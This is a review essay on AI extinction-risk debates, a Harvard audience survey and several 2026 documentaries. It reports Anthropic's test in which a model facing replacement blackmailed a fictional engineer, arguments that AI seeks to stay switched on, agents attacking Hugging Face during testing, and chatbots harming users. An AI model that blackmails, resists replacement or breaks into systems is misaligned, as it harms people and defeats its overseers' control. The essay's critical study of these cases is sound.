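The double negative may have made the swing look larger. Someone who distrusted AI had to vote for the motion, and Donvan warned the audience about this before both votes. An attendee who wrote about the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) remembered people being confused and suspected that some had first voted the wrong way. If 5 percent of the hall did so and corrected themselves at the end, that would account for 5 of the 29 points. The attendee had preferred the losing side, and Hughes ran the institute, so both had a reason to favor this explanation. Confusion could explain only part of such a large swing unless it was very widespread.

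Unlike the audience in the hall, online viewers opposed the motion, by 87 votes to 57, or 60 to 40 percent, according to Vice. Vice gives no earlier online total, so online viewers might also have moved towards distrust, but from a lower starting point. Tickets for the hall cost 15 to 42 dollars, with half off for anyone aged 35 or under, according to Shore Fire Media's *Intelligence Squared U.S. Hosts Artificial Intelligence Debate with Lanier, Rothblatt, and more*. Vice described the audience there as largely white and middle-aged. Both audiences were self-selected, and there were only 144 online votes, so neither result is a good guide to what the public thought.

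### The Soho Forum debate of 2023

On 14 November 2023, the Soho Forum debated a motion much closer to existential risk. The motion was that AI threatens humanity's survival and that government must take active steps against the threat (The Soho Forum, 2023). Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, defended it against Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur and co-author of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

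Neither The Soho Forum's *PAST EVENTS* nor Reason's page for the recording, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, gives the result of either vote, so the debate adds no evidence on whether such events persuade people.

Even with the totals, it would be hard to know how many people in the hall believed in the threat, because the motion combines two claims. Someone who thought that AI endangers humanity but wanted companies, courts or researchers to deal with it would have to vote against the motion. Such people may have been common at a society that often debates libertarian ideas. The Soho Forum's event listing, *Susan Schneider vs. Jobst Landgrebe*, gives a different wording that doesn't mention government, and the same person could have voted for that version.

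### The Harvard survey of March 2026

A survey at Harvard on 11 March 2026 recorded how each respondent's answer about the risk itself changed. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares presented his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares had to answer criticism, but no opponent gave a speech.

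Attendees answered anonymously on their phones before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked them to choose the probability of extinction or disempowerment from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Although 129 people answered before the event and 113 answered afterwards, only 89 answered both times, about half of those in the room. Kestin and Soares based their main results on these 89 so that a change in who answered would not be mistaken for a change in opinion.

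The averages use the midpoint of each answer's range. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose much more, from 50 to 70 percent, but a median calculated this way has to jump from one midpoint to the next. The share of people who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent, a net gain of about seven people.

Thirty-five people changed their answer; 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The counts below follow from the percentages Kestin and Soares give for each level of familiarity with the subject.

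| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 |

Among people who had heard a little, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else. A likely explanation is that people who already knew the arguments heard little that was new.

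Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have followed Kestin's objections better, such as the point that language models learn from human writing. That is possible, but two people are too few to establish a trend, since both would move down a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to move up or down. Attendees also rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so what they had just heard may have affected those ratings.

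Mean confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase, 0.8 points, among people who had heard only a little about the subject before. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. A skilled speaker could also have left newcomers overconfident after an hour, and the survey couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

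Before the event, 93 percent of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which left little room for that share to grow. Afterwards 96 percent agreed, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

### What a ratio of 3,734 to 1 means

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for this shift, which means the result is 3,734 times as probable if each person had about an 83 percent chance of moving up as it is if each was equally likely to move up or down. The 83 percent is 29 out of 35, the value that fits the data best.

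Under the best-fitting hypothesis, the probability of a particular sequence of 29 upward and 6 downward moves is 29/35 multiplied by itself 29 times, and then by 6/35 six times. Under the coin-toss hypothesis, it is one half multiplied by itself 35 times. Dividing the first by the second gives:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Among people who had heard a little, nine moved up and none moved down, so the best-fitting chance of moving up is 100 percent, which makes this result certain. If moving up and moving down were equally likely, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. The ratio is therefore 512:1, and both published figures are correct.

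These ratios overstate the evidence somewhat, because this method involves choosing the winning hypothesis after seeing the data. Even a single person moving up would give a ratio of 2:1. A stricter comparison treats every possible chance of moving up, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally plausible beforehand and averages over all of them. The ratios then fall to about 588:1 and 51:1, which is still strong evidence that more than luck was involved in the upward shift.

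The ratio doesn't measure the size of the shift. It leaves out the 54 people who gave the same answer twice, so it would be just as high if there had been 54,000 of them. It also ignores how far each person moved. Someone whose estimate went from 59 to 61 percent crossed into a new range and counts as one upward move, the same as someone who went from 10 to 90.

The 3,734:1 ratio doesn't show why people mostly raised their estimates. It would be the same whether good arguments persuaded them or they wanted to please the speaker. It also doesn't show whether the new estimates are more accurate than the old ones, because a talk that misled everybody in the same direction could produce an even higher ratio.

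### How far the Harvard result can be trusted

Soares, who gave the talk, and Kestin, who moderated it, wrote the paper. Soares leads an organisation that campaigns on the subject and was promoting his book, so he had an interest in finding that his talk persuaded people. This is a reason to want an independent repeat, but not to suspect the numbers, which are consistent with each other and can be checked. Kestin and Soares acknowledge many of the weaknesses.

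The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of those who came are missing from the matched results. People who disliked the talk may have left without answering the second survey. Those who stayed answered the same questions again after an hour with a speaker who thinks the risk is extreme, so they could easily guess which way their answers were supposed to move. Anonymous voting reduces the pressure to answer that way but cannot remove it.

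Kestin and Soares had no control group. They could have given the same two surveys to people at a different science lecture, to see how much answers shift when someone just has an hour to think about the question. They also did not contact people later, so nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted a week. Both additions would be fairly cheap, and the follow-up seems more important, since a change that fades by the next morning matters little for public opinion.

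The result may not carry over to other formats either. In Toronto, where two opponents had as much time as the supporters, support for the motion fell slightly. The opponents may not explain the difference, because the Toronto audience also heard different speakers, three years earlier, and voted on a vague motion instead of giving a probability.

Finally, because the question assumed largely unimpeded development, the answers are estimates of the risk if nobody intervenes, which can be much higher than a person's overall estimate. For example, someone who puts the risk at 70 percent without intervention and 10 percent with it, and thinks the two situations are equally likely, has an overall estimate of 40 percent but would answer 70 percent in the Harvard survey. If the talk convinced them that governments were likely to act, their overall estimate could have fallen during the evening while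 their survey answer stayed the same.

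## The AI Doc, 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about the same danger, opened in American cinemas sixteen days after Soares spoke at Harvard. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. The 104-minute film's producers include members of the team behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. According to Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, the directors expected to finish the film in a year but took three because both the technology and the investment in it kept growing.

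The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, and Roher then interviewed more than 40 experts, according to Sundance Institute's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. If all of the experts appear on screen, they average at most about two and a half minutes each, slightly less than the interviewees in Chris Paine's 2018 film. Roher told TheWrap that at times 12 people were working as directors, producers and editors at once.

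### A father's question

Roher opens with a clip from 1964 in which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke calls the computers of his day morons but expects a later generation to "completely outthink their makers", according to Fox News. He then says that his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant with their first child, and that he wants to know what sort of world the child will live in. He asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now.

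The question of whether to have children suits a general audience because anyone can understand the answer, but the answers are a poor guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, argues in his *Movie Review* that children are worth having even if humanity doesn't survive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, advises people to do what they would have done anyway. Accounts differ on Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer. According to Fortune (2026), he advises against bringing any more children into the world, whereas Mowshowitz remembers him speaking only for himself.

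The witnesses who expect catastrophe come first. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, says that creating things smarter and more capable than people is unsafe, and that this needs no further justification. Yudkowsky says he worries about "the abrupt extermination" of humanity rather than its collapse, according to Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026). Many sceptics would object here because they doubt that any disaster would kill everyone.

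Several reviewers repeated a line from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. Tallerico (2026), *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, reports that Harris has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". This is hearsay, and the audience doesn't learn who these friends are or why they think so. The reviewer for the film site Nonfics remembered a stronger version, in which an interviewee bluntly predicted that children born today won't reach high school.

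### Ants and blackmail

The hardest idea in this part of the film is instrumental convergence, which means that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal. Mowshowitz summarises it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, explains the idea to Roher without relying on the technical term. He says an AI system wouldn't have to hate people, but would treat them as road builders treat ants whose hill is in the way of a highway.

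Musk made the same comparison to ants and road builders in Paine's film, and it quickly answers the objection that a machine would have to be evil to be dangerous. But engineers train AI systems, while ants have no part in designing road builders, so a viewer could reasonably ask why the engineers don't just train the system to care about people. Mowshowitz can't remember hearing the word "alignment" in The AI Doc. The experts do say that developers grow their models instead of programming them, which begins to answer the question, but the directors leave out most of the explanation.

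The film tells viewers what an indifferent superintelligence might do to them but not why anyone would build one. Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, MIRI (2026), addresses this gap in a guide for people who had just seen the film, using an example that takes about thirty seconds to explain. Someone trains an AI system to paint a house red, and it does. The system may now care about red houses, or it may want approval, like bright colours, or enjoy moving its arm with a brush. Any of these motives would produce the same red house during training, so the engineers couldn't tell which one the system had until it faced a new situation.

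The film-makers use a story about blackmail to show that present systems already seek power. An AI system reads in a company's emails that it is about to be replaced and that an engineer is having an affair. It threatens to expose him. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the story as leaving Roher speechless. The audience learns how to feel about the story from his reaction, before anyone has explained what happened.

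Anthropic's researchers had invented the engineer, the company, the emails and the affair to see what their model would do. In the version they published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they had deliberately limited the model to two options, accepting its replacement or resorting to blackmail.

Many viewers may not have understood that the episode was a test. Splice Today's reviewer called it a simulated exercise, so the film may mention this, or he may have known already. Metro Weekly, Tallerico and the Sundance Institute all retold the episode without saying that it was a test, and the Sundance Institute changed the victim to a chief executive. These writers watch films for a living and had to describe this one, so ordinary viewers probably understood it no better.

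Some of the missing context would have made the story less frightening, and some more. In *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, an online video about Anthropic's tests, the presenter first says that language models won't typically blackmail anyone, then adds that all the models proved capable of it and that Anthropic admitted having no clear way to prevent it. A repeated experiment on many models is better evidence of a general tendency than one shocking anecdote, but it is worse evidence of what a model will do in a real office, where it usually has more than two options.

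Tallerico also came away from the film describing a "sentient" system that looks down on people as ants. But Ladish's argument only requires a machine to pursue a goal, not to feel anything. The directors encourage this confusion by cutting to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* when an interviewee predicts a robot uprising, the same choice Paine made eight years earlier.

### The optimists

Frightened by what he has heard, Roher asks whether there is any way to be an optimist. Mowshowitz points out that Roher is looking for relief rather than the truth in this part of the film, and admires him for being so open about it.

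The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promotes what he calls "data-driven optimism". Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, speaks for the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic and Dario's sister, are hopeful too. They and others promise a personal tutor for every student, instant diagnosis at home and cures for diseases. One expert suggests that people may have AI chips in their brains by the 2030s. Roher's son might become a poet on a Greek island or live in a space colony. They all agree that there has never been a better time to be born.

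Their main argument is that people have always feared new technology, but it has made life better anyway. Mitchell and LeCun made a version of this argument in Toronto. The record of past inventions is some evidence, but none of those inventions could outthink its makers, so it is weak evidence about the case that worries Yudkowsky. Harris and others from the first part readily agree that the benefits could be real, and deny only that they would remove the danger.

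One optimist argues instead that the question is whether people can survive without advanced AI, and gives the example of an asteroid strike. This at least compares the danger of going ahead with the danger of waiting. But if the chance of such a strike is one in 100 million, the figure Tegmark used in Toronto, protection from it wouldn't justify even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by AI. Deaths from diseases that AI might cure would have been a much stronger reason to hurry.

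The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz cites, remarked that there are better arguments that the risk is low. Diminishing returns to self-improvement would be one. Mowshowitz thinks the film shows viewers how weak the optimists' side is by letting them speak without such arguments. The lack of these arguments could just as well mean that Roher chose optimistic speakers because he wanted reassurance. Viewers who see only this film might wrongly conclude that nobody has a serious reply to Yudkowsky.

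### Present harms and the race

The third group of interviewees talk about harm that AI is already doing or could soon do. They include the journalist Karen Hao, the linguist Emily Bender and the former Google AI researcher Timnit Gebru. This part of the film covers fake nude images, a chatbot that taught someone how to kill themselves, the electricity and water that data centres use, and the low-paid workers who prepare training data.

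The directors make one of these points very well with an animation in which the Greek island where Roher's son was going to write poetry dissolves into a homeless encampment. Machines still do all the work in this version, but their owners have kept the money. Tallerico still thought the film needed much more on class and wealth, because life-changing technology rarely reaches everyone. In Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the reviewer wanted to hear more from Gebru, who appears only briefly and connects AI with the rise of "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley.

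The film's order also weakens these critics' case. By the time they appear, the pessimists and the optimists have agreed for about an hour that superhuman machines are probably coming. Bender and Gebru have long disputed that assumption, but in the film they seem to be adding a few more worries to a list.

Roher then turns to the competition between companies and countries. Harris says that someone will misuse powerful AI if everyone can build and use it without limits, and that people will lose its benefits if governments shut it down. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warns that a shutdown would work only if everyone took part, including China. The film recommends a narrow path between unlimited access and a shutdown.

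One claim in this part is that the company with the least concern for safety will win. Mowshowitz agrees that the race is dangerous but finds this claim weak. It depends on the competitors being almost level, since a company with a large enough lead could be careful and still win. It also depends on safety making a system less useful, which he thinks hasn't been true so far.

### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Roher

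Sam Altman of OpenAI tells Roher that being ahead has given the company more room for testing. When Roher asks what would happen if OpenAI lost its lead, Altman says it would depend on who had taken the lead, and that a hostile foreign government would worry him most. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic even when Roher filmed the interview. If he is right, OpenAI already lacked the lead that Altman said gave it more room for testing.

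Roher also asks how the heads of the companies will keep people safe. Altman replies that a company builds a model, tests it carefully, and then releases it "gradually, and then more and more", taking the next step only if the last one proved safe. Roher looks confused. Altman concedes that this sounds less impressive than a brilliant scientist inventing a perfectly safe system, but says he expects it to happen this way.

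LeCun defended much the same plan in Toronto, and it too assumes that failures will show up while they are still small. MIRI objects that testers can observe how a model behaves in the situations they set up, but can't infer how a far more capable one would behave in a situation nobody has seen. It quotes OpenAI's own researchers, who once wrote that current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". The flaw MIRI identifies in Altman's plan is real, although MIRI has a strong motive to look for flaws because it wants a ban on building such systems.

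Roher does not press the point. Mowshowitz defends Roher's friendly manner, arguing that someone without technical knowledge would have lost an argument with Altman and might have got only guarded answers. But Roher did not need technical knowledge to ask the obvious next question of what test result would make OpenAI stop.

Amodei wants governments to help with coordination, and Hassabis adds that it would have to be international. These are reasonable answers, but they rely on people who aren't in the film. Two empty chairs represent Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who declined to take part, and Musk, who accepted and then said he was too busy.

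### The ending and the word "apocaloptimist"

After the interviews, Roher seems ready to stop. He can't settle the question, so he resolves to be the best husband and father he can be. Lindy calls this "kumbaya bullshit", and the film goes on. Older relatives recall that when they were young, people also expected the world to end, because of nuclear weapons. The film ends with a call for viewers to contact their representatives and demand openness from AI companies, legal liability for those that test too little, and an international agreement.

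"Apocaloptimist" joins "apocalypse" and "optimist". An apocaloptimist would believe that AI could bring either a catastrophe or enormous benefits, and that people can still decide which. The economist Tyler Cowen, who liked the film more than he had expected to, wrote instead that the national security establishment will continue to make the final decisions. Yudkowsky would accept that people have a choice, but he thinks everyone will die if superintelligence is built.

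Apocaloptimism is too vague to guide anyone, however. An apocaloptimist could put the chance of extinction at 2 percent or 60 percent, and could want a worldwide ban or slightly stricter product liability. Mowshowitz takes the subtitle literally, as an account of how Roher became an apocaloptimist and why he wanted to be one, rather than an argument that he is right. On that reading, the word mostly describes the mood of a man who has decided to hope because he is about to have a son.

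The film's mixture of hope and fear resembles a common view among experts. Many researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were hopeful overall but still took the risk of extinction seriously. However, they had to give probabilities for good and bad outcomes, and the filmmakers could have asked their interviewees to do the same.

### Cinemas, streaming and the campaign

The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Oprah Winfrey gave it an episode of The Oprah Podcast before it opened. In *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, a post named after the first evening of screenings, Bensinger and Beckeck told MIRI's supporters that the film was an extremely valuable way to alert policymakers and the public, "especially if it smashes the box office".

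The AI Doc took $1,271,825 in North American cinemas, including $646,020 in its opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, the total would be about 106,000 people. The film was first available to stream at home on 14 April, according to Rotten Tomatoes. The subscription service Peacock carried it next, and by 15 September it was on Netflix.

On that day the Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film conveniently. That is roughly the number of people with access to Netflix, and the centre didn't say how many had watched the film. Access was also uneven. A reader in Australia replied that she couldn't find the film on Amazon and that the YouTube link didn't work there.

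The centre leads an impact campaign around the film. It asked its readers to tell five people about the film and to host a screening, to help create "massive public pressure" on culture, law and companies' incentives. Its campaign page has a discussion guide and a way to join what the centre calls the Human Movement. One reader heard Harris talk about the film in May at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome.

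Three of the centre's founders, Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, are also interviewed in the film. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the film ends with Harris's call to action and a QR code that sends viewers to a website. Techdirt objects that the film treats Harris as a neutral guide between the extremes, although his centre received $500,000 from Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Part of the money was for "messaging cohesion" among existential-risk campaigners.

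The grant doesn't make Harris wrong, but a viewer deciding whether to trust him would want to know about it, as with Musk and the free weekend in 2018. Techdirt's other example is less convincing. In the film, Harris is visibly moved when Roher hopes that AI might help with his father's cancer. In 2023 Harris, whose own mother died of cancer, had argued against pursuing AI for such cures because he believed it would lead to extinction, but someone can hold that view and still long for a cure.

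The campaign's demands have little to do with extinction. The centre lists seven principles, among them product testing before release, a duty of care, protection for meaningful work, and AI that doesn't pretend to be human. Only the one on internationally agreed limits comes close to the treaty that MIRI wants. The allied groups include the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research, which both work on catastrophic risk, as well as a group that campaigns on children's media and a group for Buddhists. This breadth probably helps to recruit people, but it also means that the number who join won't measure how many of them believe what Yudkowsky says in the film's first half-hour. In its own guide for the same viewers, MIRI says that humanity can't survive superintelligence with present knowledge and that governments must ban its development.

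### Balanced, or hype from both sides

Critics liked the film better than Paine's. Rotten Tomatoes counted 89 percent of 53 reviews as favourable and described the film in its summary as "a balanced inquiry into a transformative technology". Verdon and Rob Bensinger of MIRI are on opposite sides of the argument, but Verdon found the film fairly balanced in the end and Bensinger highly recommended it.

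In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, Charles Pulliam-Moore (2026) of The Verge seems to have taken their agreement as a bad sign. He complained that Roher lets "doomers and accelerationists alike" describe their most extreme forecasts with little resistance. He argued that AI companies use talk of doom as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. He found the first half more like an overlong advertisement than an analysis. He preferred the third part, in which Hao and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explain how the products reflect the companies that make them, and he wished the directors had slowed down there.

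These verdicts are compatible because they concern balance between different groups. Roher is fair to people who think superhuman AI will be terrible and to people who think it will be wonderful. Pulliam-Moore wanted a balance between those two groups together and the people who think both are exaggerating. By that standard the film suffers from false balance. However, about as many experts may believe in powerful AI as doubt it, and nobody has counted them in a way that would settle how much screen time each group deserves.

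His point about advertising fits Altman, who may gain when people think his product is immensely powerful, better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants to make the product illegal. A claim that helps a company's marketing can also still be true, so viewers would need other grounds for rejecting it.

Other critics had milder doubts. The Screen Anarchy reviewer found the film's approach frustratingly noncommittal on the surface but thought it reflected real uncertainty. The Nonfics reviewer praised the last part, saying that every documentary about a social problem needs one like it but most stop after the gloom or after the hope. The reviewer also warned that anyone already interested in AI would learn little. The critic Ty Burr, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, wrote that the film is useful as far as it goes, "but it doesn't go nearly far enough".

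Around the time of the release, Tyrell told Bui that the film has so little detail because the directors wanted an "evergreen version" of the story that would outlast the news. He accepted that a version made a year earlier or later would look very different. This is a fair reason to leave out model names and test scores, but not to tell a blackmail story without its context, because the context would not have gone out of date.

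Tyrell and Pulliam-Moore also disagreed about the film's timing. In March, Amodei was fighting the Pentagon over access to Anthropic's technology, and Altman was being criticized for a deal with the Pentagon. Tyrell thought the news made the film more relevant, while Pulliam-Moore thought it made Roher's gentle questions about the future look shallow.

### Ghost in the Machine

A second AI documentary, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, opened at Sundance a day before Roher's. Veatch paid for the film herself and built it from Zoom calls, according to anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis*. Roher mostly asks technologists what AI will do, while Veatch asks philosophers, historians, cultural critics and AI researchers where the idea of AI came from. She traces it to eugenics, the discredited movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost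 in the Machine' draws a damning line* reports that she believes the politics of men such as Musk and Peter Thiel follow from these origins.

Veatch begins with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler. In 2018, Paine had presented Tay as one of several software failures leading to something worse. Veatch treats Tay as a warning about the people and ideas behind the software, one that Silicon Valley failed to heed.

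Bender appears in both films and warmly recommended Veatch's. Thornwood (2026), in *Emily M. Bender featured in the new documentary Ghost in the Machine*, quotes her as calling it "rich, historically grounded and well-researched". TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) welcomed it as a Molotov cocktail thrown at AI hype, while The Film Stage (2026) found it effective but "disappointingly mundane". Nonfics dismissed it as another documentary that offers only doom, though the threat in this film is a small group of powerful men rather than a machine that escapes control.

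Veatch's history is a reason to be careful about whom to trust, but it doesn't show whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A field with shameful origins could still produce machines that nobody can control, or machines that never become very capable. The history might matter more to the idea of superintelligence. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and some descriptions of superintelligence extend that scale upwards. If there is no such scale, those descriptions are confused. Even so, a system that beats people at practically every mental task could be dangerous however its abilities are ranked.

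### After the summer of 2026

The film ends with Roher deciding to be hopeful, but by the autumn he sounded less so. On 8 October he and Harris appeared on Democracy Now!, an American news programme, which introduced the film with the hacks and other AI incidents that had happened since its release. Roher said "I'm really scared" and described struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

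Harris told Democracy Now! that the race would change once the competitors feared a defeat for everyone more than a defeat by each other. A company that fears losing to a rival above everything else will keep racing whatever the others do. If all the companies believed that the race would probably end badly for all of them, each would prefer that everyone stopped. But a company that stops alone may gain nothing, since a rival can still build the dangerous system. Fear can make companies and governments want an agreement, but they would still have to negotiate one and check that everyone keeps it.

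Altman had told Roher that OpenAI would test its models carefully before releasing them step by step. The July attack on Hugging Face makes that answer harder to accept, because the agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing them. He could reply that the damage was limited and that OpenAI learned from it, as his plan requires.

The attack also gave people who watched the film on Netflix in September more reason than cinema audiences in March to mistake the blackmail story for another real incident, because they had probably heard news of AI systems breaking into real companies. They therefore had more need of someone on screen to tell them that it was a test.

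Nothing published about the film has yet measured its effect. Its audience score on Rotten Tomatoes, 87 percent from more than 100 ticket buyers, shows that most of them enjoyed it. One of the site's reviewers was "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI" after seeing it, and another was worried about the future, but neither said what they had thought before. John Lyden's article in the *Journal of Religion & Film* is a review, not a study of viewers.

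The most detailed account by a newcomer is Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*. The writer normally avoids technology documentaries and had been "blissfully burying" her head in the sand about AI. She clicked on the film because of the question on its Netflix picture, what AI is, and was surprised that experts struggled to answer it. Afterwards she could explain why competition between companies makes them careless. She thought it possible that AI would destroy the world by itself, but worried more about the race between companies, manipulation, and what governments and armies might do. A matched survey could show whether her response is typical, but it would need a comparison group, because the Netflix release came in the same weeks as a wave of television interviews about AI and extinction.

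## AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About, 2026

*AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* is a two-hour British documentary, directed by Nick Holt, that tells the history of AI largely through Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create the technology and now spends much of his time warning people about it. It premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on 6 June 2026. Channel 4, a public-service broadcaster, scheduled it for 10pm on Thursday 12 November, two months after *The AI Doc* reached Netflix. Unlike Daniel Roher in that film, Holt chose one main witness.

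### Access and editing

In *BTS*, a trade-magazine article about the making of the film, Holt told Creamer (2026) that Channel 4 had asked in 2024 for a film about AI. Nobody on the team had a scientific background. They decided early on to leave out anything technical, partly because others could explain it better and partly because the field was moving too fast. They wanted a human story and found it in Toronto, where Hinton's modesty and dry humour charmed them.

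Holt says they reached Hinton just after he had left Google. The timing is a little off, since Hinton left in May 2023 and Holt started work in September 2024, according to Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc*. Hinton was free to speak by then and had his own reason to take part. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he tells the film-makers his reputation makes him a spokesman and he has a duty to use up that reputation on this cause.

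Holt and his editor, Ben Brown, went through a large amount of unseen archive material. One researcher found footage from the late 1980s in which people in a television studio laugh at Hinton for believing that computers might one day think. The team also found unused film of OpenAI's creation. Barbara Broccoli, a former producer of the James Bond films, saw an early cut and joined as an executive producer. Holt thought the race for AI could easily be a Bond plot.

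Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI gave interviews. TechRadar's *How to watch AI* (2026) also lists Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk appear only in footage shot by others. Holt tried to get an interview with Altman but failed, and instead interviewed the creator of Yahoo Mail, who had introduced Altman to Musk.

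### A history told as a childhood

The chapters follow a child's development, from conception to early adolescence. New York Theater's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About, at Tribeca Festival* (2026) describes the order of events most fully. Holt begins slowly, showing Hinton pottering about his island home and picking up insects, then Hassabis as a nine-year-old chess prodigy who explains that he likes winning. The pace then increases. Musk warns in an old clip that "we are summoning the demon", starts OpenAI with Altman, and falls out with him. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, helps remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, but Altman soon returns. Amanda Askell and Anthropic's chatbot Claude appear next.

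About twenty minutes before the end, Holt slows the pace again for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia reads aloud some of the messages between Sewell and the chatbot. She sued the company, and they settled in January 2026.

Hinton's father was an entomologist who discovered a stage of metamorphosis, and Holt uses insects to represent AI about to become more powerful. Hinton describes AI as a new species. The comparison makes the film more memorable, but it also assumes that AI systems would care about surviving, as animals do. Animals try to survive because evolution favoured those that did, whereas engineers train AI systems for other purposes, so the assumption needs to be justified.

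The title appears only in the film's last moments. It came from a chatbot, which Holt had asked for a catchy title for a documentary about how AI began and the concerns people have "about it/you". New York Theater asks whether the chatbot was misleading people out of self-interest. A simpler explanation is that irony is a common way to make a title catchy. Holt told Variety that he used no AI in making the film, but the title is an exception.

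### How the catastrophe would happen

TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026) says that Holt spends almost no time on the benefits of AI and doesn't go far into what might come next. The reviewer calls the result "freeform anxiety" and means it as praise, because Holt set out to give a warning. New York Theater was less satisfied, calling the film too arty and ambitious to be a clear guide to a complicated subject.

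The main argument on screen comes from Hinton, who asks, after a clip of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, how many examples people know of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. He has asked this for years, and in December 2024 he gave one example, a mother controlled by her baby. Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře* reports his explanation that evolution had worked hard to make that possible.

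There are more exceptions when the gap in intelligence is small. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and Yann LeCun made a similar point in Toronto when he said that those who want to lead are generally not the smartest. Hinton would answer that he means a far larger gap, like that between an adult and a three-year-old. But the examples all come from nature, where nobody designed the more intelligent party. They are a reason to worry about control, but they don't show that engineers cannot achieve it.

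Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that Hinton has elsewhere used the familiar argument that a system needs to stay in existence to achieve its goals. This argument does not depend on comparing AI with animals. In a German documentary of November 2026, he gave an example of what might follow, in which AI competes with people for energy and concludes that it would have more electricity if they used less. Together, the argument and the example would explain the danger to viewers better than HAL does.

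Garcia's story is the film's strongest evidence of harm that has already happened. Holt told Variety that it showed how speed of release had taken priority over safety, and he pointed out that Character.AI now has safeguards it lacked when Sewell was using the chatbot. If he is right, the case supports one part of the argument about extinction, that competing companies won't always be careful enough. It doesn't support the claim that people will lose control of AI, because the company was still able to change its product and did so.

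### From 60 Minutes to Channel 4 News

Hinton had been making his case to broadcasters for three years when Channel 4 showed the film. The table lists his answers on how likely the worst outcome is.

| Date | Programme | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | CBS, *60 Minutes* | No figure, but he can't see a path that guarantees safety |
| December 2024 | BBC radio | 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years |
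| Filmed between 2024 and 2026 | Holt's documentary | We might be finished, but he doesn't know |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10 percent is not an unreasonable estimate |
| November 2026 | *Channel 4 News* | "A significant chance" |

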